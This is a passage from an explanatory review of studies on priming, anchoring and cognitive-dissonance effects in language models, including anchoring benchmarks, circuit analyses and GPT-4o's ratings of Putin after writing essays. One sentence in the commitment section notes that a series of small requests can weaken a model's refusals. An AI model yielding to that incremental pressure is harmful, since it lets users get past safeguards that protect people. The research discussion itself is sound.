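The similarity between people and post-trained models calls for caution, because in this task a model's context contains each noun together with the model's earlier answer, so the model can do well by copying that answer. When Ren and Wang replaced the earlier answers with dots, the base models kept only about 15% of their gain, so most of the apparent priming by the word came from the answer next to it. Without the answers, the post-trained models did worse on repeated nouns than on new ones. Ren and Wang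 suggest that these models treat the incomplete record as evidence against their earlier judgement, but say that a general tendency to avoid repetition, learned in post-training, could also be involved.

### Why rarer forms prime more

People show an inverse frequency effect, in which less expected forms prime more strongly. The verb "give" usually takes the double-object form ("The doctor gave the judge a book"), so a prepositional sentence ("The doctor gave a book to the judge") increases later prepositional sentences more than a double-object sentence increases later double-object ones.

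The inverse frequency effect helps to decide between two theories of human priming. According to one, a form stays active for a while after use. This explains why people repeat the form, but not why surprising forms prime more strongly. According to the other, people constantly predict what they will hear and adjust their knowledge of the language when they are wrong. Bigger errors lead to bigger adjustments, so this theory predicts the effect directly. The two theories are compatible, and some psychologists accept both.

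*Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?* (Zhou, Frank and McCoy, 2025) applies this reasoning to models. Gradient descent is error-driven because it changes the weights more when the model's prediction is worse. Some theorists think in-context learning imitates gradient descent while the weights stay fixed. If only error-driven learning can produce the inverse frequency effect, and a model shows the effect from context alone, then the model must be computing something like an error signal as it processes the text.

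They used 22 verbs and measured how strongly each model associated each verb with the prepositional form. They then measured how often the model favoured a prepositional target after a prime with that verb. The inverse frequency effect predicts that this rate will fall as the association gets stronger, after both kinds of prime. When a verb usually takes the prepositional form, a prepositional prime should raise the preference for prepositional targets less, and a double-object prime should lower it more.

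As a check, Zhou and colleagues first trained GPT-2 Small briefly on each prime, which changed its weights. Both slopes were negative, one of them reliably. With the prime only in the context, three sizes of GPT-2 showed no reliable slope. Llama 2 showed one consistently only after double-object primes, and only when the recipient was a pronoun ("gave him a book"). GPT-3 (davinci-002) showed one after both kinds of prime when the recipient was a pronoun, but otherwise the 95% intervals included zero. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the effect grows with model size, although GPT-2, Llama 2 and GPT-3 also differ in their training data. Jumelet and colleagues likewise report that rarer elements in a prime increase priming.

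The size of the GPT-3 effect can be checked against a simple error-driven rule. Let *b* be the share of prepositional uses that the model expects for the prime's verb, *s* the share of prepositional targets before priming, and *k* the fraction of each error that the model corrects. The share of prepositional targets should then be

$$s+k(1-b)\ \text{ after a prepositional prime,}\qquad s-kb\ \text{ after a double-object prime.}$$

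Both lines fall with slope *k*, and the gap between them is also *k*. GPT-3's two slopes with pronouns are equal, at 0.078, but the gap is 0.403 − 0.223 = 0.18, more than twice as large. Under this rule, over half of GPT-3's priming doesn't depend on surprise. Noise in the estimates of *b* would flatten the slopes, so the true proportion could be smaller.

Equal slopes could also arise if some verbs make one form more likely in the next sentence, whichever form the verbs appear in. Priming with the same verbs in sentences that use neither form, such as "The doctor drew a card", would test this.

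A model could show even a clean inverse frequency effect without computing an error. Suppose half of all writers use a rare form 5% of the time and the other half use it 35% of the time. A predictor that only infers which kind of writer it is reading starts by expecting the rare form 20% of the time. After one sentence with the rare form, the second kind of writer is much more probable, and the expectation rises to 31%. A sentence with the common form raises the expectation of that form only from 80% to 83%. The rare form has the stronger effect because it is better evidence of which kind of writer produced the text.

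Next-word training rewards this sort of inference. A predictor that makes it could be called error-driven in function, since it shifts further when its prediction was worse, but so could nearly any good predictor of varied text. Zhou and colleagues limit their claim to behaviour. Their results show that larger models adjust to surprising sentences somewhat as people do, but not that the underlying process resembles gradient descent or human learning.

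Which form is primed more also depends on how researchers measure the increase. Pucci and colleagues found that priming produced a larger relative increase in double-object sentences, the rarer form in their data, but a larger absolute increase in prepositional ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that the rare form rises from 2% to 6% of completions and the common one from 10% to 20%. The rare form triples and the common one doubles, but the rare form gains 4 percentage points and the common one 10. A difference in log-probabilities measures relative change, so it would show a larger effect for the rare form. Pucci and colleagues' comparison is also rough, because the software that labelled the completions found only about 60% of the double-object sentences that human annotators had marked.

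### Taking the prime away

On the error-driven theory, a prime leaves a lasting change in the speaker's knowledge of the language. People with amnesia show structural priming even when their memory of the prime sentence is impaired. In a model with fixed weights, deleting the prime from the context removes its effect completely. GPT-2 Small after its brief training on a prime is closer to the human case, since the change is in its weights and deleting text would not reverse it. A model that passes the inverse frequency test can therefore still differ from people in whether priming lasts once the prime is gone.

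Removing the prime also shows how much of a resemblance it caused. In *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, Eberstadt (2026) had 16 Llama and Gemma models take over one speaker's turns in recorded human dialogues. The post-trained models' replies shared more grammatical patterns with the previous turn than the human replies did, but much of this overlap would have been there whatever the other speaker had said. Their replies also overlapped more with unrelated turns than the base models' replies did, and their overlap increased less when the actual previous turn replaced a random one.

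## Anchoring: numbers that pull later estimates

Whereas a prime makes one wording more likely than another, an anchor shifts a numerical estimate, so researchers can measure its effect in the same units as the anchor. In the best-known experiment, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65. They said whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of United Nations members, and then estimated the percentage themselves. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

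Jacowitz and Kahneman later introduced the anchoring index, which divides the gap between the estimates by the gap between the anchors:

$$AI=\frac{\text{median}_{\text{high}}-\text{median}_{\text{low}}}{\text{anchor}_{\text{high}}-\text{anchor}_{\text{low}}}=\frac{45-25}{65-10}=\frac{20}{55}\approx 0.36$$

An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means that the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors did. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, put the usual human range at 0.4 to 0.6. (This is a different group from the Huang and colleagues who reported the tree-trunk conversation.)

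### Two explanations of human anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust, but stop too soon. If they stop at the first value that seems plausible, people who start low will end near the bottom of their plausible range, and those who start high near the top. This account predicts more anchoring when people know less, because their plausible range is wider, and less anchoring when they think for longer or try harder.

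In 1997, Strack and Mussweiler proposed a different explanation, selective accessibility. When people consider whether the percentage could be 65, they recall facts that fit a high figure, such as how many African countries they can name, and those facts are still in mind when they make their own estimate. If this is right, a number seen in passing should have less effect, because it gives people nothing to check. Recalling facts that point the other way should also reduce anchoring, and Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer reported in 2000 that it does. But Wong and Kwong reported in the same year that 7,300 metres and 7.3 kilometres have different anchoring effects, although they are the same length, so the digits themselves seem to matter too.

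In a language model, anchoring could simply be a context window effect. In most documents, a number just before a question about a quantity is somewhat relevant to the answer, and numbers often recur. The model may therefore give more probability to a number that has just appeared, and perhaps to similar numbers, without any adjustment or selective recall.

### Evidence and irrelevant anchors

Following a number isn't always a mistake. Suppose an estimate is a weighted average of *m*, which is what the person or model would have said anyway, and the anchor *a*:

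$$\text{estimate}=(1-w)\,m+w\,a$$

With two anchors and the same *m*, the difference between the estimates is *w* times the difference between the anchors, so the anchoring index equals *w*. If the errors in *m* and *a* are independent and roughly normal, the most accurate weight is

$$w=\frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2+\sigma_a^2}$$

where σ*ₘ* and σ*ₐ* are the typical sizes of the two errors. Someone whose guesses are usually off by 20 points, and who hears a figure from a source that is usually off by 10, should give that figure a weight of 400/500 = 0.8. An index of 0.8 can therefore be correct, while the wheel's 0.36 is an error, because a wheel carries no information and deserves no weight. Only an anchor that the person or model can recognise as random or irrelevant tests for bias.

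Borjigin and colleagues built this distinction into AnchorBench (2026), a benchmark that separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, similarly kept the number fixed and changed its stated source. For each of 50 factual questions, the prompt gave a number that was either 1.5 times the true value or the true value divided by 1.5. One version of the prompt attributed the number to an unrelated random-number generator and another to a reliable reference source. Jhang calculated the index on logarithms so that large quantities wouldn't outweigh small ones.

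When the number was random, Qwen3-8B had an average index of 0.946. The high anchor was 2.25 times the low one, and an index of 0.946 means that the answers differed by a factor of about 2.15, so the model came close to copying a number that the prompt described as random. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had an index of 0.039, and the averages for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were also small. Some of these indexes may be low because the models could answer correctly without relying on an anchor. Jhang's preliminary screening indicated that GPT-6.1 Sol and two Gemini configurations could do this for many of the questions.

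Earlier scores may also influence models used as graders. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seven of eight models gave lower grades when they read metadata that included an earlier score than when they read no metadata. But an earlier score can be evidence of quality, and the metadata contained more than the score, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an irrelevant number.

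### Fjords and slot machines

Huang, Bie and colleagues wrote a set of 100 test questions, called SynAnchors, with help from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Sixty follow the two-step procedure used in human studies. For example, a model might first say whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then estimate how many it has. The other 40 put an irrelevant number before the question, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about the weight of a pelican. The researchers generally asked each question 100 times in each condition.

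They counted a two-step question as anchored if the high and low anchors produced reliably different answers and the index was above 0.4. They counted a slot-machine question as anchored if the answers with and without the number differed reliably and by more than 20% on average. The table gives results for seven of the 11 models.

| Model | Average index, two-step questions | Two-step questions anchored | Slot-machine questions anchored |
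|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.50 | 50.0% | 61.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 47.7% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 31.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 0.32 | 33.3% | 5.0% |

Huang, Bie and colleagues conclude that most models are anchored at least as strongly as people, but only six of the 11 reach 0.4, and GPT-4o and both reasoning models fall below it. The slot-machine figures in the last column are more informative. They fall much more steeply from the smallest models to the largest, although the comparison is rough because the two kinds of question have different thresholds. The larger models may have largely stopped following irrelevant numbers while still following numbers that could be hints. For example, a user who asks whether there are more than 2,500 fjords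 has probably chosen 2,500 for a reason.

The slot-machine measure compares a prompt that has an extra sentence with one that doesn't, so it can't separate the effect of the number from the effect of the added sentence. It also counts a change in either direction, so a model whose answers moved away from 114 would count as anchored. The two-step index has the same problem because the researchers took its absolute value.

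### Matching the text around the number

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) used a tighter control in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*. They took 100 questions from a public collection of human anchoring studies and gave four small models nine possible answers to each, including the true value and both anchors. Each prompt began with a sentence that mentioned a slot machine and a number. In the control version, a string of Xs with the same token count replaced that number.

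In all four models, low anchors lowered the average answer and high anchors raised it. Owusu and colleagues report each shift as a fraction of the range of options, so adding the sizes of the two shifts gives a rough anchoring index. The index is about 0.25 for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and 0.34 for its post-trained version, compared with about 0.08 and 0.09 for the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Anchoring therefore occurs even with an irrelevant number and a matched control, at least in small models.

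The effect also depended on the number of options. With nine options, the post-trained Qwen model's answers shifted in the expected direction for both anchors on 66% of the questions. With two options, they did so on only 2%, and high anchors lowered the average answer. Neither explanation of human anchoring would lead us to expect this.

Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, used answer probabilities instead of sampled answers. For each of six older open models, including GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B, the study calculated the log-probability of every answer from "0%" to "100%", rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1, and took the expected value. Because the original experiment may be in the models' training data, Valencia-Clavijo used the question about African countries only as a check and based the main results on similar questions about other groups, such as Asian or French-speaking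 countries. Some versions also replaced the anchors 10 and 65 with other pairs 55 apart.

With the original pair of numbers, the median shift across the six models was 7.17 percentage points, an index of 0.13. The shift in people was 20 points, but that figure comes from a single question, so the comparison is loose. The models' shifts mostly remained positive with different numbers, so recall of the famous pair is unlikely to explain them.

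Valencia-Clavijo also estimated the anchor's contribution by deleting parts of the prompt in every possible combination. In GPT-Neo-125M, the high anchor often raised the expected answer but had a lower estimated contribution than the low anchor. Both results are possible because the measure averages the change in log-probability over all 101 answers. If an anchor makes high answers more likely and low answers less likely by the same amounts, that average can be zero no matter how far the estimate moves.

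### What low confidence explains

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) found that gpt-oss-120B had an anchoring index of exactly 0 on real facts, but its answers followed the anchor almost completely on invented quantities, such as figures for commodities that don't exist. Telling the model that it was in a study of anchoring didn't change this pattern.

Bose notes that this would also be a rational use of the only signal available. In the weighting formula, a model with no idea of the answer has a very large σ*ₘ*, so it should follow almost any anchor that carries some information. Bose found no value close to the human one of about 0.49, possibly because of the choice of questions. The model seems to have known the real facts and could not have known the invented ones, whereas most people have a rough idea of how many African countries there are.

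Owusu and Feldman looked at confidence more directly in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (2026). According to Owusu and colleagues' summary, models can resist an anchor when they are confident and wrong, while models with low confidence are susceptible even when they are accurate. Confidence therefore seems to matter more than accuracy. Human anchoring also increases with uncertainty, as the adjustment account predicts, so the comparison with humans holds for this moderator.

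But very simple arithmetic predicts it too. Suppose an anchor adds 2 to the score that a model gives to the matching option, and suppose the model turns scores into probabilities in the usual way. The odds of that option then rise by a factor of *e*² ≈ 7.4, whatever they were before. Take one model that gives its preferred answer 98%, the anchor option 1%, and all the other options together 1%. Take another that gives the correct answer 20% and each of the other eight options 10%. The anchor option then rises to

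$$\frac{0.01\times 7.4}{0.99+0.01\times 7.4}\approx 7\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.10\times 7.4}{0.90+0.10\times 7.4}\approx 45\%$$

The same push leaves the first model's answer unchanged, even if that answer is wrong, but moves the second model away from the right answer. Nothing in the calculation involves adjusting from a starting point or recalling facts.

Owusu and colleagues' results fit this picture. In the post-trained Qwen model, a high anchor changed the score difference between the correct option and the anchor option by 7.1 on average, about three times as much as in the base model (2.3). But the average answer moved only about one and a half times as far as in the base model. In Llama, post-training increased the change in scores from 0.31 to 1.41, while the shift in the average answer fell from 0.042 to 0.023 of the range. Post-training may have made these models more confident,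 so that moving their answers took a larger change in scores, but the researchers didn't test that explanation.

Both people and models are easier to anchor when they are less confident, but the mechanism may not be the same. Almost any system that combines a new number with what it already knows will shift its estimate more when it knows less. It is harder to explain why an irrelevant number gets any weight at all, and low confidence doesn't explain that for people or models.

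### Following the anchor through the network

Huang, Bie and colleagues took ten questions on which Llama-3.1-8B had been anchored, disrupted the model's internal values, and then restored them one place at a time to see which restorations brought the original answer back. In the two-step questions, the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered, but only in roughly the first half of the network, and the model's own reply of "Higher" or "Lower" hardly mattered. This limited evidence gives little support to the idea that the model anchors itself by committing to a comparison, although the comparison could still affect it while it reads the question.

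Owusu and colleagues looked for circuits, small sets of connections that carry an effect. They ranked connections by their estimated influence on the score difference between the correct option and the anchor option. To test a circuit, they ran the control prompt, kept the circuit's values, and replaced all other values with those from the anchored prompt. If the circuit carries the effect, the model should behave as it would without the anchor. With the best method, the circuits recovered most of the score difference using only a small part of the network.

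Low and high anchors involved much the same circuits. About two thirds of the top 5% of connections were the same, and a circuit found with low anchors worked nearly as well for high ones. Under selective accessibility, we would expect at least some difference, since a high anchor should bring up different facts from a low one. But the anchor was one of the nine options, so the circuit may partly be a general mechanism for matching an option to a number in the prompt. Such copying needn't involve any facts about the subject.

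The effect was concentrated in earlier layers in Llama, which matches what Huang, Bie and colleagues found, but in the middle and later layers in Qwen. Small circuits also transferred poorly between some base models and their post-trained versions. For low anchors in the base Qwen model, the model's own best 5% of connections recovered 92% of the difference, while the best 5% from the post-trained version recovered only 29%. An engineer trying to suppress anchoring by editing a circuit would have to find the circuit again after post-training.

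### Prices as a hard case

Anchoring is difficult to separate from sensible inference when the anchor is a price. An opening price can carry information about what the seller hopes to get, so a buyer who responds to it may be reasoning well. This problem affects *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, in which Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) simulated negotiations and instructed the selling model to use anchoring, for instance by opening with a high price. The anchors influenced the negotiations, though reasoning models were less susceptible. The researchers found no significant link between susceptibility and the personality traits they gave the models.

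In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini to recommend a price for a product based on a detailed brief. They added suggested prices, attributed to sources ranging from an intern to a reputable consulting firm. Across more than 350,000 recommendations, the suggestions influenced both models, but their influence weakened as the suggested prices became economically implausible. Claude generally gave more weight to suggestions from more credible sources, while GPT-5.4 Mini did so mainly when the suggestion matched the price it would have recommended anyway.

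Much of this is what we would want from an adviser. A consulting firm, or even an intern, may know something about the market that the brief leaves out. Because these sources may be informative, unlike a wheel of fortune, a suggestion's influence isn't enough to show bias. Cohen and Hage-Youssef found better evidence of a fault when they gave the models less information. They made the economic figures vague, or removed the costs and target margins, and the influence of the suggestions hardly changed. An adviser who knows less should rely more on outside advice, as the weighting formula implies. However, the missing figures may not have increased the models' uncertainty about their own prices, which would weaken this argument.

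When Cohen and Hage-Youssef repeatedly asked Claude to reconsider, nearly all its responses to distant but plausible suggestions either matched the suggested price exactly or stayed close to its original recommendation. Because so few answers fell in between, this looks more like accepting or rejecting the suggestion than adjusting towards it.

An average hides this difference. Suppose a model would recommend $40 without a suggestion, and somebody suggests $80. If half the answers are $40 and half are $80, the average is $60, which looks like a weight of 0.5 on the suggestion even though no answer was near $60.

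The SynAnchors results may contain a similar mixture. In ten of the 11 models, the average two-step index is within four points of the share of questions counted as anchored. For GPT-4o, the figures are 0.34 and 36.7%. This would happen if the index for each question were close to either 0 or 1, as it was in Bose's experiment. Other mixtures could give similar figures, so only the results for individual questions would show which mixture is present. The human median is ambiguous in the same way, since each person saw only one number on the wheel.

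### Getting rid of the anchor

A clean-slate run deletes the anchor, so it is more interesting to test whether remedies based on explanations of human anchoring also work on models while the number is still in context.

Huang, Bie and colleagues tried several remedies on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which without them were anchored on 34.7% and 40.0% of all questions. Asking the models to think carefully raised the figures slightly, to 36.8% and 43.0%. Under the adjustment account, effort should help, but the standing instructions told the models to answer concisely, which left little room for extra work. Relevant background facts should also help, by narrowing the range of plausible answers, but they made no difference to Qwen's total and raised Llama's to 50.5%. Giving the models another turn to improve their answers also made anchoring worse.

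A two-stage prompt that first had the model set out a standard for its answer worked best. It reduced Llama's figure to 24.7% but left Qwen's at 40.8%. Training the models on unanchored conversations improved each figure by at most three points.

The reasoning models' low scores suggest that writing out reasoning reduces anchoring, as the adjustment account predicts. However, Huang, Bie and colleagues didn't test the same models with reasoning switched off, so differences in size and knowledge could explain some of the advantage. They also found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the anchor more often in its reasoning on questions where the anchor affected its answer. They take this to mean that other information dilutes the anchor when reasoning goes well, but a model with little information about a question would also be likely to mention the anchor more, because it has no other number to use.

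Jhang tested another remedy previously tried with people, asking for five weighted estimates instead of one. With random anchors, this reduced Qwen3-8B's index from 0.946 to 0.338. But it raised the index from 0.039 to 0.197 on gpt-oss-120b, which had barely responded to random numbers before.

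## Commitment and consistency: does a model come to agree with what it wrote?

Commitment concerns what people have said or done themselves, whereas an anchor usually comes from someone else. Psychologists study commitment mainly by asking people for a small favour before a large one, or by getting them to argue for something they oppose.

Asking for a small favour first is called the foot-in-the-door technique. Freedman and Fraser reported in 1966 that people agree to a large request more often if they have already agreed to a small one. They suggested that saying yes changes a person's attitude to some part of the situation, such as the activity or the person asking. According to Isenberg and Brauer, the most popular explanation is that people infer their attitudes from their behaviour. For example, someone who has put a campaign's sticker on their car would conclude that they support the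 campaign.

A series of small requests can also weaken a language model's refusals, but next-word prediction could explain this as well as commitment could. Isenberg and Brauer report that two-step requests generally work better on people when more time passes between the steps and when a different person makes the second request. Checking whether models show the same two patterns might help separate the explanations, because an effect of the context window gives no reason to expect either pattern.

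### Why free choice should matter

Getting people to argue against their own view is called induced compliance. In 1959, Festinger and Carlsmith had people do a tedious task and then paid them either a little or a lot to tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. The people paid less ended up liking the task more. Later researchers mostly used essays. For example, a student who opposes higher tuition fees writes arguments for them and then reports their own opinion. Students' opinions typically moved towards what they had written, and moved further if the experimenter had told them they were free to refuse.

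Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance attributes the shift to discomfort. The student opposes higher fees but has just argued for them, and since they can't take back the essay, they change their opinion. A student who was ordered to write the essay has an excuse, so they feel less discomfort and have less need to change. Bem's self-perception theory explains the shift without discomfort. It holds that people work out their attitudes much as an observer would, by looking at what they did and in what circumstances. Students who chose to write the essay can therefore take it as evidence of what they think, while those who were ordered to write it can see it mostly as evidence of obedience.

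Both theories predict a larger shift under free choice, but for different reasons. Both predictions differ from choice-supportive bias, the tendency to overrate an option after picking it. A third explanation, self-persuasion, doesn't require discomfort or choice. People who spend five minutes thinking of arguments for higher fees may find some of them convincing.

### The human experiment in 39 laboratories

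The largest test of induced compliance didn't find the choice effect. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, recruited 4,898 people in 19 countries. They based the procedure on a 1983 experiment that had only ten people per group and reported an effect of *d* = 2.40. (Cohen's *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups.)

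In nearly all the laboratories, the unwelcome policy was a rise in tuition fees. Experimenters told one group to write in favour of it. They told a second group that taking part was entirely voluntary, asked for their agreement, and had them sign a form. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other policies for the university to look into. People who had a choice rated their freedom to decline at 6.50 out of 9, compared with 4.44 for people who had none, so the manipulation worked.

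Opinions of the fee rise were nearly identical with and without choice, at 2.60 and 2.66 out of 9 (*d* = −0.03). The group that wrote about other policies rated the rise 2.14, so writing the essay had a small effect (*d* = 0.26).

This is hard to explain with self-perception theory, since an essay written on orders should reveal little about its writer. Dissonance theory fits the results somewhat better, because people who wrote in favour of the rise reported more inner conflict than people who wrote about other policies. But the writers who felt most conflicted liked the policy less afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that discomfort drives the change. Self-persuasion fits the opinions well but doesn't explain the conflict. Vaidis and colleagues don't think their experiment can rule out self-persuasion.

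### GPT-4o writes about Putin

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, ran the essay experiment on GPT-4o through the ChatGPT website, with the memory feature off. Each conversation had three steps:

1. The researchers asked for an essay of about 600 words arguing that Vladimir Putin is a good leader, or that he is a bad one. In control conversations, they asked for an essay about the normal distribution.
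2. They announced an unrelated task and told the model not to base its answers on the essay but to give its "true perceptions".
3. They asked it to rate Putin from 1 to 7 on his overall leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic policies and his vision. They asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation, so that no rating could influence another.

Study 1 had 150 conversations, 50 for each kind of essay. All the requests for essays about Putin used the free-choice wording. The ratings moved strongly towards the position taken in the essay, with a difference of *d* = 3.78 between essays for and against him. The Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* reports that GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership about 1.5 points higher after choosing to write in his favour than after choosing to write against him, and his effect on Russia about 2 points higher. The *d* values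 are not comparable with human ones, because repeated runs of one model differ much less than people do.

Study 2 had 900 conversations and varied whether GPT-4o was offered a choice of side. In the choice version, the researchers told it that it could "freely choose," but that they already had some essays on one side and needed more on the other. In the no-choice version, they told it which side it must argue and added, for instance, "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin." The table gives the average ratings, which Lehr and colleagues rescaled so that 0 is the overall average and each unit is one standard deviation.

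| Essay | No choice | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 |
| Normal distribution | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| Against Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 |
| Gap between for and against | 1.759 | 2.322 |
| Gap as *d* | 3.23 | 4.18 |

Choice widened the gap by 0.563, or about a third. Most of the gap was there without it.

Lehr and colleagues accept that a context window effect, in which praise in the context makes more praise likely, may explain the shift in the no-choice version. But they argue that this effect would be the same whether or not the model had a choice, so the extra third must have another cause. Psychologists explain the importance of choice in people by a sense of self, and Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has developed "some functional analog" of one.

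The simplest version of the context window account predicts the wrong direction for the effect of choice. Both requests for a favourable essay open by saying that the study needs essays casting Putin as either a good or a bad leader. After that, the no-choice request mentions only the favourable side, while the choice request mentions essays against Putin and asks again for a case that he is "either a good or a bad leader". If only the tone of the words mattered, the no-choice request should have produced the larger shift.

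The choice effect is unlikely to have arisen because GPT-4o wrote better essays when it had a choice and was then persuaded by them. The researchers had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin for clarity, attitude to him (in two separate questions), and how satisfying they would be to a reader who agreed. The differences were small, and some were the opposite of what this explanation predicts. The essays against Putin were slightly milder when GPT-4o had a choice, though its later ratings of him were harsher. Controlling for Claude's scores reduced the choice effect only from 0.563 to 0.528. However, four scores can't capture everything in a 600-word text that might affect the next answer.

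### The wrong half looks human

Lehr and colleagues regard the choice effect as humanlike, but they regard the shift without choice as unusual in people and therefore as a sign of some process peculiar to language models. The results from the 39 laboratories suggest the reverse, since people shifted even when they were told what to write, and having a choice did not increase the shift. GPT-4o's sensitivity to choice matches the textbook account of people more closely than the replication results do.

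That weakens the inference from the effect in GPT-4o to a self, though the effect is no less real. The inference assumes that choice plays this role in humans. A model could also have learned the textbook pattern from the many descriptions of dissonance experiments in its training data.

Not every model shifts, either. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemma 2 to play the participants in three classic experiments, including the tedious task. When the model only played a character, its attitudes didn't change in any of them. They did change when the researchers gave it a series of questions based on Festinger's theory, Bem's theory, or Aronson's version of dissonance theory, in which dissonance arises only from threats to a person's view of themselves as moral or competent. The simulations differ from Lehr and colleagues'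 experiment in too many ways to say why Gemma 2 and GPT-4o gave different results. Matyas and colleagues also adjusted the scenes by hand until the theories produced the expected results. Because all three theories could produce them, we can't tell from the human pattern alone which theory, if any, describes what happens inside a model.

### The objection and the reply

Cummins, Elson and Hussey attacked the conclusion in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* (2025). Their argument has three premises:

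1. Seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can change a model's answers in extreme and unintuitive ways.
2. Explaining such changes doesn't require anything like a sense of self.
3. GPT-4o's ratings of Putin follow the slant of an essay whether or not GPT-4o wrote it.

The third premise comes from their own test and concerns the basic shift. Dissonance requires a conflict between what someone thinks and what they themselves did. If another author's essay moves the ratings too, then GPT-4o is responding to the content of its context, and a conflict with its own behaviour isn't needed to explain the shift. The first two premises concern the choice effect. "You can freely choose" and "I insist" are worded differently, so a difference between the answers that follow them may be just another case of sensitivity to wording.

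The authorship test is less damaging to Lehr and colleagues' argument than it looks, because they had already allowed that a context window effect might explain part of the shift. They took the extra effect of choice as evidence of a self, and the influence of other people's essays on GPT-4o doesn't explain the effect of choice.

In their *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues deny that they treated the model as human. They say they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, and had stated that the results don't indicate sentience. They also present new data which, they say, invalidate their critics' evidence. If GPT-4o follows its own essays more closely than other people's, the third premise is doubtful. The first two would be unaffected, since they don't depend on who wrote the essay.

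The dispute over mimicry is partly about terminology, and Lehr and colleagues' terms vary. In the preprint, they describe the effects as "emergent mimicry" but also say that GPT-4o has developed the kernels of a "motivational drive" towards consistency. The preprint's title refers to cognitive consistency, a general term, while the published title refers to cognitive dissonance, a particular theory. A pattern in the ratings could justify calling the effects mimicry, but claiming a drive requires more evidence.

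### One wording on each side

Study 2 had 900 conversations but only one choice wording and one no-choice wording for each kind of essay. It therefore estimates the difference between those particular prompts very precisely, but gives much weaker evidence about the difference between having a choice and not having one.

Suppose, with an invented figure, that rewording a request without changing its meaning typically moves the gap between essays for and against Putin by 0.4 in either direction. Two wordings picked at random would then typically differ by

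$$\sqrt{0.4^2+0.4^2}\approx 0.57$$

even if choice had no effect at all. That is as large as the effect in Study 2. More conversations with the same two wordings wouldn't help. With 20 wordings on each side, the typical chance difference between the averages would fall to 0.57/√20 ≈ 0.13, and an effect of 0.563 would be convincing.

Nobody knows whether 0.4 is realistic here, but Lehr and colleagues' pilot studies offer some hints. In one of them, run through OpenAI's API, the researchers removed GPT-4o's choice in two ways. They either ordered it to write for a given side or told it that they had assigned it to that side at random. The gap between essays for and against was 1.25 after the order, 1.64 after the random assignment and 2.15 with free choice. Random assignment leaves no more choice than an order does, yet switching from an order to random assignment produced about two fifths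 of the supposed choice effect. Lehr and colleagues suggest that an order makes the lack of choice more obvious, but an order is also ruder. With about 20 conversations per group, the difference between the two no-choice wordings could also be chance.

In another pilot, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership style at 2.94 after being told to write about the normal distribution, and at 2.52 after being offered a choice of what kind of essay to write about it. Neither request mentioned Putin. The change in wording had also unintentionally caused ChatGPT to save a memory in every choice conversation and in none of the others. The researchers suspect that this disturbed the ratings, and they switched the feature off in the main studies.

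The twelve pilots gave mixed results on the effect of choice overall. Choice had no clear effect on ratings of leadership style in either of the two pilots that measured it, and the four ratings in the main studies don't include it. The researchers registered their plan for Study 2 before collecting its data, so they didn't drop the item after seeing the main results. But the choice effect may not extend to every opinion about Putin, let alone to opinions in general.

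### Prediction can take account of choice

A more basic weakness is the assumption that next-word prediction would ignore choice. A good predictor would use the offer of a choice, because it is in the context along with the essay. When people choose to write an essay praising a politician, the rest of their writing probably agrees with the essay more often than when a teacher assigns them the side.

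Take a predictor that is working out what the author of a text thinks. Suppose that 30% of authors admire the politician. Given a free choice, 90% of admirers and 30% of everyone else would write the favourable essay. After reading an essay that its author chose to write, the predictor should put the chance that the author is an admirer at

$$\frac{0.3\times 0.9}{0.3\times 0.9+0.7\times 0.3}=\frac{0.27}{0.48}\approx 56\%$$

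If the author was ordered to write the essay, and everyone obeys such orders, the essay is no evidence of the author's opinion, so the chance that the author agrees with it stays at 30%. The predictor therefore predicts a warmer rating after a free choice than after an order, even though it has no drive to be consistent and feels no discomfort.

This is close to Bem's theory, in which people interpret their own behaviour as an outsider would. A model that continues the assistant's side of a conversation may interpret the character it is writing in a similar way. This could be called a thin analogue of a self, since the same calculation works for any author. It would also explain why the choice effect could persist despite the instruction to give "true perceptions", since a freely chosen essay is some evidence of them.

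### Controls that would settle more

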